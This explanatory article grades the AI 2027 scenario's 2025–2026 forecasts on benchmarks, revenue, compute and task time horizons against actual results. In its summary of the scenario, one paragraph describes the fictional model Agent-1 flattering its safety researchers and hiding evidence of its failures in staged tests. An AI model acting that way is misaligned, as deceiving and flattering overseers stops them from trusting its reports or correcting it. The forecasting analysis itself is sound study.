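# AI 2027's predictions for 2025 and 2026, scored against events

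## What did AI 2027 predict for 2025 and 2026?

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop, told a few months at a time. It runs from the unreliable AI assistants of 2025 to superintelligence at the end of 2027, and defines superintelligence as an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario on 3 April 2025. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads the American AI industry and uses each of its models to help build the next one. The chapters on 2025 and 2026 contain many dated claims, often with numbers, that readers can now compare with events.

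Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who wrote an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021. His co-author Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, described how the team divided the work in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision, and Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024. Thomas Larsen, who had run an AI policy organisation, joined about six months later. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

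AI 2027 was written in chronological order. The team wrote the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, wrote that, and continued until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again, many times. They also extrapolated trends, ran about 25 tabletop exercises (role-played rehearsals of a crisis) and took comments from more than 100 people. The finished story has two endings, one in which the AI companies race on and one in which they slow down, but it is the same in both versions until late 2027.

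Lifland said that the team made the compute forecast early and used it in the scenario more or less directly. He said the forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and of what would follow, came later and mainly explained reasoning already in the story. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) considered his figures for the world's chip production and its distribution relatively well informed, and his breakdown of how a leading company would use its chips a best guess. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote parts of the scenario, worked out how such a company might reach $100 billion a year in recurring revenue by mid-2027.

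### The story to December 2026

AI 2027 predicted that the public would first see AI agents in mid-2025. Agents are programs that carry out a task on a computer in many steps instead of only answering a question. Companies would advertise them as personal assistants that could order a burrito or add up the month's expenses, and the agents would ask before buying anything. They would struggle to attract many users. In a footnote, AI 2027 predicted that agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a benchmark of basic computer tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models from different dates. OpenAI's agent Operator scored 38% on OSWorld, and a typical skilled non-expert human scores 70%.

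AI 2027 predicted that specialised coding agents would do better than general ones. They would take instructions through office chat programs such as Slack, make substantial changes to code on their own and sometimes save their users days of work. It forecast that they would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software. Research agents would spend half an hour searching the internet to answer one question. The agents would still be unreliable in practice, and the best performance would cost hundreds of dollars a month.

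In AI 2027, OpenBrain is building the biggest data centres ever by late 2025. They have computing power equal to 2.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip the scenario uses as its unit of computing power. They have cost $100 billion so far and draw 2 gigawatts (GW) of power. OpenBrain trained its best public model, Agent-0, with 10²⁷ FLOP (arithmetic operations), compared with 2 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-4. The new data centres will allow a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP. AI 2027 calls this a thousand times more than GPT-4, but by its own figures it is five hundred times. Other companies are three to nine months behind OpenBrain.

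OpenBrain also finishes training Agent-1 in these months and keeps it in-house. Agent-1 is good at many things and very good at helping with AI research, because OpenBrain's priority is to speed up its own work. The training that teaches it to code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker, and it could substantially help a terrorist design a bioweapon. OpenBrain assures the government that the model will refuse such requests. The company's safety researchers cannot tell whether the model's honesty is deep or shallow. Agent-1 often flatters them, and in a few staged tests it hides evidence that it has failed at a task. In ordinary use, AI 2027 predicts nothing as extreme as the incidents of 2023 and 2024, such as when Google's Gemini told a user to die. A footnote limits this prediction to behaviour that users did not prompt.

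The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* predicts that in early 2026, Agent-1 helps OpenBrain make algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without AI. The web edition defines this as an AI research multiplier of 1.5: one week of research with AI yields as much progress as 1.5 weeks without it. The multiplier counts all the time that research takes, including the wait for experiments to run, so a tool that doubles the speed at which engineers write code may raise it by much less. It also covers only progress in algorithms. *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to computing power, so a multiplier of 1.5 would speed up overall progress by roughly a quarter.

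Several competing public models now match Agent-0, including an open-weights model that anyone can download and run. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1, which AI 2027 compares to a "scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". Agent-1 knows practically every programming language and solves well-specified problems very fast, but it fails at simple long tasks such as beating a video game it has not played before. In the footnotes, it scores 80% on OSWorld and 85% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. AI 2027 equates the Cybench score with the ability of a top professional team on tasks that take such a team four hours. On RE-Bench, a set of well-defined problems in AI research engineering, Agent-1 scores 1.3, the level of top experts who have eight hours for each problem.

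AI 2027 predicts that AI companies will triple their revenues over 2025, OpenBrain's valuation will reach $1 trillion, and annual spending on data centres will double to $400 billion. OpenBrain's security lags behind this growth. The company reaches only the second of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND, which means it can fend off low-priority attacks from capable hacking groups but is far from being able to defend against nation states.

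In AI 2027's scenario for mid-2026, export controls have left China with about 12% of the world's AI computing power. Some of it is in smuggled chips, and much of it is in domestic chips about three years behind the frontier. China's best AI company, the fictional DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models. The General Secretary of the Communist Party, who had distrusted software companies, now commits fully to AI and begins to nationalise AI research. China builds a guarded development zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, which receives over 80% of the country's new AI chips. Chinese intelligence plans to steal OpenBrain's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the leadership debates whether to steal Agent-1 immediately or wait for a better model.

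In AI 2027's scenario for late 2026, OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini, which is ten times cheaper than Agent-1. The stock market has risen 30% that year. The job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil because AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches, but people who can manage teams of AIs earn a lot. Ten thousand people march against AI in Washington. The Department of Defense slowly starts working with OpenBrain. In the PDF, the department "quietly begins" contracting OpenBrain directly, but on the website it "significantly begins scaling up" such contracts, which is a stronger prediction.

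AI 2027 has Agent-2 in training in January 2027, already able to triple the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. The superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer can, but faster and cheaply, arrives in March. The scenario's December 2026 therefore falls just before coding is fully automated, which makes it a demanding standard for the real December 2026.

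### The checkable predictions

Many of the figures do not appear in the story itself. The table below shows whether each one comes from the text, a footnote, the "key metrics" panel of the web edition, or Dean's compute supplement. "Restated" marks figures from the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), which put numbers on what the scenario had depicted. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip. Annualized revenue is the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year.

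| Subject | Date in the scenario | Prediction | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Mid-2025 | 65% | Footnote |
| OSWorld | Early 2026 | 80% | Footnote |
| SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | 85% | Footnote |
| Cybench | Early 2026 | 85% | Footnote |
| RE-Bench | Early 2026 | 1.3 | Footnote |
| Time horizon at 80% success | End of 2026 | About 3 working weeks | Restated |
| Training compute, Agent-0 | Public by late 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | Text |
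| Training compute, Agent-1 | Training July 2025 to February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Supplement |
| Training compute, Agent-2 | Training April 2026 to March 2027 | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | Supplement |
| AI research multiplier | Early 2026 | 1.5 | Text |
| AI research multiplier | End of 2026 | 1.9 | Restated |
| OpenBrain's revenue | 2025 | $14 billion for the year | Supplement |
| OpenBrain's revenue | End of 2025 | $18 billion annualized | Restated |
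| OpenBrain's revenue | 2026 | $35 billion for the year | Panel |
| OpenBrain's revenue | 2026 | $45 billion for the year | Supplement |
| OpenBrain's revenue | 2026 | $55 billion annualized | Restated |
| OpenBrain's valuation | June 2025 | $500 billion | Restated |
| OpenBrain's valuation | By early 2026 | $1 trillion | Footnote |
| OpenBrain's valuation | 2026 | $2.5 trillion | Restated |
| Data-centre spending, world | 2025 | $400 billion | Footnote, supplement |
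| Data-centre spending, world | 2026 | $600 billion | Supplement |
| OpenBrain's data centres | Late 2025 | 2.5 million H100-equivalents, $100 billion, 2 GW | Footnote |
| OpenBrain's peak power | 2026 | 6 GW | Panel |
| New AI power in the US | By early 2026 | Over 5 GW | Footnote |
| AI power, world | 2026 | 38 GW | Panel |
| AI power, world | 2026 | 29 GW | Supplement |
| China's AI computing power | Mid-2026 | 3 million H100-equivalents, 12% of the world's | Text, footnote |
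| DeepCent's lag | Mid-2026 | About 6 months | Text |
| Stock market | 2026 | Up 30% | Text |
| Anti-AI protest in Washington | Late 2026 | 10,000 people | Text |

Some of these figures conflict. The $55 billion and the $35 billion for 2026 can both be right, because a fast-growing company earns far more in its last month than in its average month. But the panel's $35 billion is inconsistent with Dean's $45 billion, since both are totals for the same year. Scoring against the lower figure makes events look faster relative to the scenario. The power estimates for 2026 also differ by 9 GW. The panel's $1 trillion for "global AI capex" is the cost of owning all the AI computing power in use at the time, not one year's spending, so it should not be compared with the $600 billion in the table.

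The time horizon needs more caution than the other predictions. It is the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. An 80% horizon of three working weeks means that a model succeeds at four in five tasks that would take a skilled person about 120 hours. AI 2027 doesn't give the three-week figure. The AI Futures Project took it from the statistical model behind the scenario, choosing a central run among those that reach the superhuman coder in March 2027. A hand-made run of the group's newer model, set to the same speed, has a horizon of about a year by the end of 2026. Both runs are compatible with the story, so whether real progress matches the prediction depends on which run is used.

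### What kind of forecast it was

The title AI 2027 suggests more confidence in that year than its authors had. In a note added to the web edition in November 2025, they explained that 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches top human experts at practically all mental work), and that their medians were somewhat later. The mode and the median can be far apart. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and 2028 a 15% chance, and spreads the remaining 65% thinly over the decades after, 2027 is the most likely year, but the forecaster still sees an 80% chance that AGI will not arrive that year.

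The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's April 2025 median for AGI as 2028 and Lifland's as 2031, with Lifland's median for the superhuman coder at 2030. In his launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander advised readers to treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Lifland later called it roughly his own 80th percentile for speed, meaning he saw about one chance in five that the world would move at least as fast as the scenario. On balance, then, the authors expected events to run somewhat behind the scenario's schedule.

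AI 2027 calls its forecast through the end of 2026 "substantially more grounded" than what follows, partly because that period was near and partly because the forecast largely extends straight trend lines in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 on, AI contributes to its own development in the scenario, which makes those trends steeper. AI 2027 says events in this later period could plausibly unfold up to about five times faster or slower than it describes.

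If a single event in AI 2027 doesn't happen, such as the creation of a development zone at one particular power plant, that should count less than a missed trend. Lifland told AXRP that the team aimed for the most likely course on the big questions, then filled in details that it knew to be individually unlikely. The team didn't simply choose the most likely event every month, because a drastic event with a 3% chance of happening in any month would then never be included, even though it has about a 52% chance of happening at least once over two years.

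### Which claims outsiders can check

The clearest predictions in AI 2027 are numbers with dates, such as 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. Scorers still have to decide which day ends "mid-2025" and whether to accept a company's own test result, but two careful people should reach similar scores.

Scoring AI 2027's descriptions takes judgement. AI 2027 describes agents that "struggle to get widespread usage", a market for junior programmers that is "in turmoil", and a model that resembles an employee. Two readers can agree on every fact about a job market and still disagree about whether it is in turmoil. Some descriptions were also safer predictions than others. The AI Futures Project conceded that its account of how companies write down rules for their models' behaviour was already true when it was published.

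Other claims concern company secrets. Only people inside an AI company know how much computing power went into a model, how long the model ran internally before its release, or how well the company's security would hold up against a foreign intelligence service. The AI research multiplier is also in this group, although it looks like a number that could be checked on a given date. Outsiders can't observe how fast a company's research would have gone without AI, and even its staff can only estimate it. This is a problem because the scenario's argument depends more on the multiplier than on any benchmark score.

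For the numbers that can be checked, the authors use a measure they call pace, which is the time a change takes in the scenario divided by the time it takes in reality. If revenue reaches some level in 6 months in the scenario and 9 months in reality, the pace is 6 ÷ 9, or 0.67. A pace of 1 means on schedule, and 2 means twice as fast as the scenario. Pace can also be calculated before a level is reached. If real revenue after 12 months matches the scenario's revenue after 9, the pace so far is 0.75.

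The February 2026 grading put the overall pace at about 0.65, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 0.7 and 0.9. Seven of the fifteen numbers in the February grading concern computing power, so the overall figure depends a good deal on how much weight a grader gives them.

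## Did AI models reach the forecast benchmark scores on time?

AI models reached 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, about nine months later than AI 2027 forecast. They passed 65% on OSWorld at most six months late, and 85% on Cybench almost exactly on time. On RE-Bench, a Google model came within 0.03 of the forecast score in February 2026.

This section measures delays from 30 June 2025 for "mid-2025" forecasts and from 31 March 2026 for "early 2026" forecasts. Other cut-off dates are defensible and can change a delay by a couple of months.

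### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, each based on a real issue, such as a bug report, that developers resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the developers' fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. One set fails on the old code and passes if the fix works, and the other checks that the rest of the software still works. A problem counts as solved only if every test passes, and the score is the percentage of problems solved.

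Most of the benchmark's problems are small. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard from a company that runs its own tests of models, lists 194 problems that take less than 15 minutes, 261 that take between 15 minutes and an hour, and 45 that take longer. A high score therefore shows that a model can make many short, well-described repairs, but it is weaker evidence about how the model would do on long projects.

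When AI 2027 forecast a score of 85% for mid-2025, the best score was about 72%. The AI Futures Project graded the forecast against the 74.5% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. By that measure, the best score rose 2.5 points instead of the 13 that the scenario expected. The project was slightly generous about the date, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025.

Scores rose by about six more points that autumn and then stalled. Claude Opus 4.5 was at 80.9% on 24 November 2025, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, There's AI For That's dated list of results that companies have reported for their own models. In February 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reported 80.6% for the new Gemini model, 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 80.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Like AI 2027, respondents to a public forecasting survey had predicted too high a score, with a median forecast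 of 88% for the end of 2025.

A model first passed 85% in April 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) of Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the abilities and risks of a model that it had not released to the public. A LessWrong discussion of the report, *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, gives the model's score as 93.9%. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days later, and There's An AI For That lists its score as 87.6%, so the month is the same if only released models count. The delay is about nine months from the end of June 2025, or seven from the end of August.

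Anthropic measured both of these scores itself. R&D World's *Mythos leads 17 of 18 published comparisons* (2026) cautions that nobody had independently verified the Mythos figures. Independent tests put some of the same models several points lower. Vals AI gives every model the same minimal harness, the software that connects a model to the code and lets it act, with a command line as the only tool. In this setup, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 82.0%, both below the forecast level. Claude Opus 4.8 later reached it with 88.6%, and by 1 September 2026 Claude Opus 5 led the table with 97.0%. Vals AI then stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores were so close to the maximum.

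The gap between 87.6% and 82.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 is more than half the size of AI 2027's original miss, so the choice of harness matters a good deal. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that a major upgrade to the institute's harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026 also raised scores significantly. Developers have also used slightly different sets of problems. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 because some did not run reliably on every company's machines. Differences of one or two points between companies are therefore poor evidence about which model is better, but a few missing problems can't explain a miss of more than ten points.

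### Did flawed tests cause the miss?

OpenAI announced on 23 February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. It had created the benchmark in 2024 by having experts review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and keeping 500. Its new audit covered 138 of the 500, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaw they reported.

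The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one problem asks for a tool to read a certain kind of annotation in Python code. Its tests require a function name that the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description had not requested. One description covers a single mathematical bug, but the tests come from a human fix for three bugs. Another 5.1% had other faults.

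These percentages apply only to problems that a strong model often failed, not to the whole benchmark. Of the 138 problems, 59.4% is 82, or 16.4% of the full 500. If all 82 were impossible to solve without luck or prior knowledge, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, slightly below AI 2027's forecast of 85%.

Mid-2025 models were still well below that ceiling, however. They had room to gain 11.6 points over the starting score of 72% on problems without a reported flaw, but they gained only 2.5. Claude Opus 4.1 failed about 127 problems, so even if those included all 82 flawed ones, it also failed about 45 others. Better tests would have raised its score, perhaps above 85%, but they would also have raised the starting score, and AI 2027 would presumably have forecast a higher number. The flaws explain only a small part of the miss in mid-2025.

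The ceiling is a better explanation for the plateau at around 81% between November 2025 and February 2026, although there is evidence against it there too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* doubts that flawed problems capped scores at 80%. Earlier analyses had put the share of bad problems at only 5 to 10%, and across all the models Epoch AI had run, 87% of the problems had been solved at least once. This pooled figure overstates what any single model can do because it includes each model's lucky successes, but it suggests that many of the supposedly impossible problems were solvable in practice.

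Later scores are stronger evidence of this. At 93.9%, Claude Mythos Preview solved about 470 problems. Even if it solved every other problem in the set, it must have solved at least 51 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered flawed. By the same arithmetic, Claude Opus 5 solved at least 67 of them in Vals AI's test. A model could do this by remembering the answers or by guessing what the hidden tests require, which is easier if it knows a project's conventions well.

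### Why a late hit counts for less

There is a serious possibility that models solved some problems from memory, because the problems and their solutions are public and companies train their models on public code. This is called contamination. OpenAI first noticed it in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. One problem's tests required a parameter that its description did not explicitly mention. While working on it, the model recalled that the project's developers had added such a parameter in about version 4.1 of the software.

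OpenAI then tested for contamination more systematically by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns, adjusting its approach based on what worked. All three models could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem description for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number, and included the correct line numbers. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had been trained on.

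Anthropic disputes that explanation for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *SWE-bench*, an online summary of this part of the system card, Anthropic had a Claude model estimate how likely it was that each solution came from memory. That model looked for copied code and distinctive comments, and ignored similarities that any competent programmer's solution would share. Anthropic also ran a rule-based check for verbatim overlap. A companion page, *Section 6*, reports that Mythos Preview's gains remained at every threshold Anthropic tried for excluding suspect problems. This is good evidence that copying was not the main cause of the jump from 81% to 94%. It is weaker evidence against partial memory, such as remembering a function's name, because a solution can use that knowledge without resembling the original.

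A solution can also pass the tests without being good enough for a project to accept. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers from three of the 12 projects to review solutions that had passed the automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of them. The three projects account for 95 of the 500 problems, so the sample is limited, but METR found it representative in terms of how often models pass. The human fixes in the sample changed only about 17 lines of code on average. If maintainers reject many solutions to problems this small, a model that scores 85% on the benchmark can do noticeably less than 85% of the work.

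For these reasons, 85% in April 2026 is weaker evidence of ability than the same score would have been in mid-2025. AI 2027 used that score as a sign that coding agents could do substantial independent work. The models did improve a great deal over this period. In Vals AI's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 40% of the problems that take one to four hours, and Claude Opus 5 solved 90%. It is hard to tell from this benchmark how much of that gain would carry over to unfamiliar software.

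OpenAI recommended replacing the older test with SWE-bench Pro, in which it had found less contamination. In February 2026, the leading models in Google DeepMind's comparison scored between 54% and 57% on SWE-bench Pro and about 80% on the older test. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro as well and estimated in *Separating signal from noise* that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

### OSWorld

OSWorld tests whether a model can operate a computer. Its 361 tasks are simple jobs on a Linux machine, such as adding page numbers to a document or duplicating slides in a presentation. After each task, a script checks whether the computer is in the right state, and the score is the percentage of tasks completed.

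AI 2027 forecast scores of 65% in mid-2025 and 80% in early 2026, up from the 38% scored by OpenAI's Operator. Epoch AI reported a best score of 66.3% at the end of 2025, then corrected it to 72.6%. Both figures exceed 65%, so models had reached that score by December at the latest, no more than six months late. The corrected figure was 7.4 points short of 80%, with three months to go. It is unclear when a model first reached 80% on a comparable version of the test.

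The phrase "comparable version" is needed because OSWorld's maintainers keep changing the test. Greg Burnham, quoted by Epoch AI, points out that a July 2025 update altered most of the tasks and that the maintainers have since rewritten the instructions for a tenth of them. Another tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages, which can change from one day to the next. The test that models took in December 2025 was therefore different from the one AI 2027 referred to that April, and part of the gain in scores could come from easier or clearer tasks. OSWorld 2.0 is a separate, harder test, so scores on it can't show whether these forecasts came true.

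AI 2027 is also inconsistent about what the scores mean. One footnote puts a typical skilled non-expert human at 70%, and another at 80%. By the end of 2025, models had passed the first figure but not the second. Neither comparison shows that a model can use a screen and mouse as well as a person. Epoch AI notes that models can do much of OSWorld without the graphical interface, for example by typing commands. Typed commands work well for numbering the pages of a document, but they are little help with a shopping website, which is the kind of errand that AI 2027's personal assistants run.

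### Cybench

Cybench consists of hacking exercises from professional "capture the flag" competitions. In each exercise, the organisers hide a piece of text, the flag, behind a weakness in a program or website, and competitors submit the flag to prove that they exploited the weakness. Cybench scores usually refer to the unguided version, in which the model must complete the exercise without hints about the intermediate steps.

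AI 2027 forecast a score of 85% for early 2026. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose from 35% around the start of 2025 to 82% at the end of the year. Vellum, a company that sells software for building AI applications, cites Anthropic's system card as showing that Claude Mythos Preview solved 100% of the exercises in April 2026. A model must have passed 85% between the start of January and 7 April. If "early 2026" means January to March, the forecast came true on time or at most a week late.

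The Cybench forecast was AI 2027's best benchmark forecast. It was also bold, since the median respondent to the forecasting survey expected a score of only 62% by the end of 2025. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that the group's own staff, who also took part in the survey, did particularly well on Cybench relative to other respondents.

The meaning of the score is less certain than the date models reached it. AI 2027 treated 85% as the level of a top professional team, but the exercises come from past competitions, and competitors often publish their solutions, so contamination is possible here too. In a competition exercise, a weakness is also known to exist and success is clear, while a real attacker may search for weeks without knowing whether there is anything to find. Once a model scores 100%, the benchmark can't measure further improvement. When Anthropic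 summarised the hacking abilities of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it cited newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

### RE-Bench

METR's RE-Bench measures research engineering, the practical work of building and improving AI models. It has seven open-ended problems, such as making code run faster on a graphics chip or fine-tuning the language model GPT-2. Each problem comes with working code, and the task is to improve the result as much as possible.

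The seven problems have different units, so METR converts each result to a common scale, where 0 means no improvement on the starting code and 1 means matching the human experts' reference solution. The final score is the average across the problems. A model that beats a reference solution scores above 1 on that problem, and Epoch AI calculates from METR's estimates for each problem that the highest possible average is about 1.82. AI 2027 forecast a score of 1.3 for early 2026, which meant clearly beating the reference solutions on average.

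At the end of 2024 the best score was 0.61. A year later the best was 1.13, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro achieved on only five of the seven problems. In February 2026, Google DeepMind reported 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in its Deep Think mode, which spends more computation on each answer. On one problem the model cut the running time of a program from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution.

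A score of 1.27 is 0.03 short of the forecast, and differences in measurement are larger than that. Google DeepMind gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 1.04 in the same document, 0.09 below the figure that Epoch AI uses. Developers have also tested few models on RE-Bench. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have beaten Gemini 3 Pro in 2025 if someone had tested them. It is unclear whether any model has since scored 1.3, but one probably would if tested, given how far later models improved on other coding tests. The forecast therefore seems about right. Kokotajlo and Larsen were less accurate in the forecasting survey. According to the AI Futures Project, RE-Bench was their worst question relative to other respondents because they expected faster progress.

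Of the four benchmarks, RE-Bench is the closest to AI 2027's central claim, that AI will speed up AI research, but a model can match experts on it and still be of limited use to a research team. Epoch AI describes the problems as unusually clean. A model quickly learns whether a change has helped and rarely has to manage several pieces of work at once, while a real project can involve millions of lines of code. Google DeepMind also judged that Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score was still below the company's alert threshold, the score at which it would begin to worry that a model might automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

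### Forecasts and results

| Benchmark | Forecast | Actual score | Forecast level first reached | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% in mid-2025 | 74.5% in August 2025 | April 2026 | About 9 months (7 from the end of August) |
| OSWorld | 65% in mid-2025 | 72.6% at the end of 2025 | By December 2025 | At most 6 months |
| OSWorld | 80% in early 2026 | 72.6% at the end of 2025 | Unclear | Unclear |
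| Cybench | 85% in early 2026 | 82% at the end of 2025, 100% in April 2026 | Between January and early April 2026 | None, or about a week |
| RE-Bench | 1.3 in early 2026 | 1.27 in February 2026 | Unclear | Unclear, but 0.03 short in February |

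## Can AI now do tasks as long as the scenario's curve implied?

AI almost certainly can't yet do tasks as long as the scenario's curve implied. The statistical model behind AI 2027 implied an 80% time horizon of about 120 working hours by the end of 2026. In May 2026, the best published figure was 3 hours and 6 minutes. METR's measurements from November are higher but still point to much less than 120 hours.

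### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times skilled humans on a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, and uses the time they need as the length of each task. The tasks must range widely in difficulty, because tasks easy enough for the models of 2019 can't be used to measure the models of 2025. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR combined three sets of tasks to cover this range. One consists of single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, and another, RE-Bench, consists of eight-hour problems.

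Each model then attempts the tasks, and METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to its success rates. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task of length t is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly 50%. A horizon of two hours refers to a person's working time, and the model itself may finish in a few minutes.

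METR takes both the 50% and 80% horizons from the same fitted curve, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains. Models fail more often on longer tasks, so the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time is always shorter than the length at which they succeed half the time. The difference is large because the curve is fairly flat. A post in *tdko's Shortform* by tdo (2025) gives METR's August 2025 results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those figures give the curve a slope (k) of about 0.8, so halving the length of a task multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by only about 1.8. Taken literally, the same curve gives GPT-5 a 99% success rate only on tasks of about half a minute.

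### The curve in AI 2027

AI 2027's website included a graph in which the 80% horizon rises towards a superhuman coder in early 2027. The growth is superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before.

In the superexponential version of the authors' model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Suppose the horizon starts at 15 minutes and the first doubling takes 5 months. The next takes 4.5 months, and the one after that about 4. Going from 15 minutes to 120 hours takes almost nine doublings, which would take about 45 months at a constant rate but only about 30 months with the shrinking intervals. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months in total, so the model's horizon becomes infinite at that point.

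The model applies the 10% to effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms), not to months. AI that helps with research makes effective compute grow faster, so the horizon accelerates for a second reason. Even the runs that the authors called exponential therefore grow faster than exponentially over time.

### Titotal's critique and the authors' reply

In June 2025, a pseudonymous writer called titotal published a long critique of this model. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* answered it late that year, after an earlier, shorter reply from the authors.

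One of titotal's objections was that the starting horizon doesn't affect the date on which the horizon becomes infinite. The 50 months in the example above depend only on the first doubling time and the 10%, so the curve would become vertical on the same day if the horizon started at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The authors answered that nobody should change the starting horizon alone, because a much weaker AI would be at an earlier point on the curve, where doublings take longer. This is a reasonable answer, but the date is still very sensitive to how much easier each doubling gets, which nobody can measure well. The authors' later model uses 8% instead of 10%, which in the example moves the vertical point from 50 months to more than 62.

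Titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it fitted the past poorly, implying that AI tools had once made research slower than it would have been without AI. The authors traced this to a bug in the model's estimate of AI's contribution to research. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the model had AI speeding up research by a factor of 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. Fixing the mistakes that titotal found delayed the median date for the superhuman coder by about nine months. Together with corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the authors' own, these fixes moved the median under Lifland's assumptions from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The authors paid each critic $500 and maintained that the model had been worth publishing.

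The main disagreement was about the shape of the curve. Titotal argued that many curves fit the few available data points and lead to very different futures, and that AI 2027's authors had little reason to prefer theirs. The authors agreed about the data, and conceded that the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 was only weak evidence for a superexponential trend. They relied instead on two theoretical arguments, and said they should have given superexponential growth more than the 45% weight it had in the original model.

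Their first argument is that an AI much better than people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon, because METR defines a task's length by how long humans take to do it. If a finite amount of effective compute can produce such an AI, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The argument gives little indication of when that faster growth would begin. They admit that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before AI reaches that level, although they think this is unlikely.

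The second argument is that longer tasks depend more on skills that carry over from one long project to another. Going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks mostly requires more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000 years to 2,000 years would mostly require planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes. Lifland guessed, based on his experience of coding, that the effect becomes substantial at task lengths somewhere between weeks and months. If he is right, measurements on tasks that take a few hours can't settle the argument, and the model's curve bends too early.

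### One set of measurements, two grades

Titotal had also noticed that no run of the model had produced the curve on AI 2027's website. Lifland compared the curve with runs in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and agreed that it did not represent them. In its February 2026 grading, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that the graph contained an error. It found that progress on the 80% horizon had been 0.66 times as fast as in the original curve and 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the April 2025 model.

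Both grades use the same METR measurements but compare them with different curves, which reach the horizon that real models had at the end of 2025 on different dates. Real models reached that horizon about nine months after AI 2027 came out. A pace of 0.66 means the drawn curve reached it after six months, around the start of October 2025. A pace of 1.04 means the central run reached it in the first half of January 2026, slightly after the real models did.

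Later data also show real models well behind the drawn curve. A commenter on tdo's post read the curve as showing a horizon of about 4 hours at the end of 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of just over 3 hours, appeared in April 2026, a year after AI 2027. Real models thus took 12 months to reach a level that the curve had passed within nine, so their pace was at most 0.75 times the curve's.

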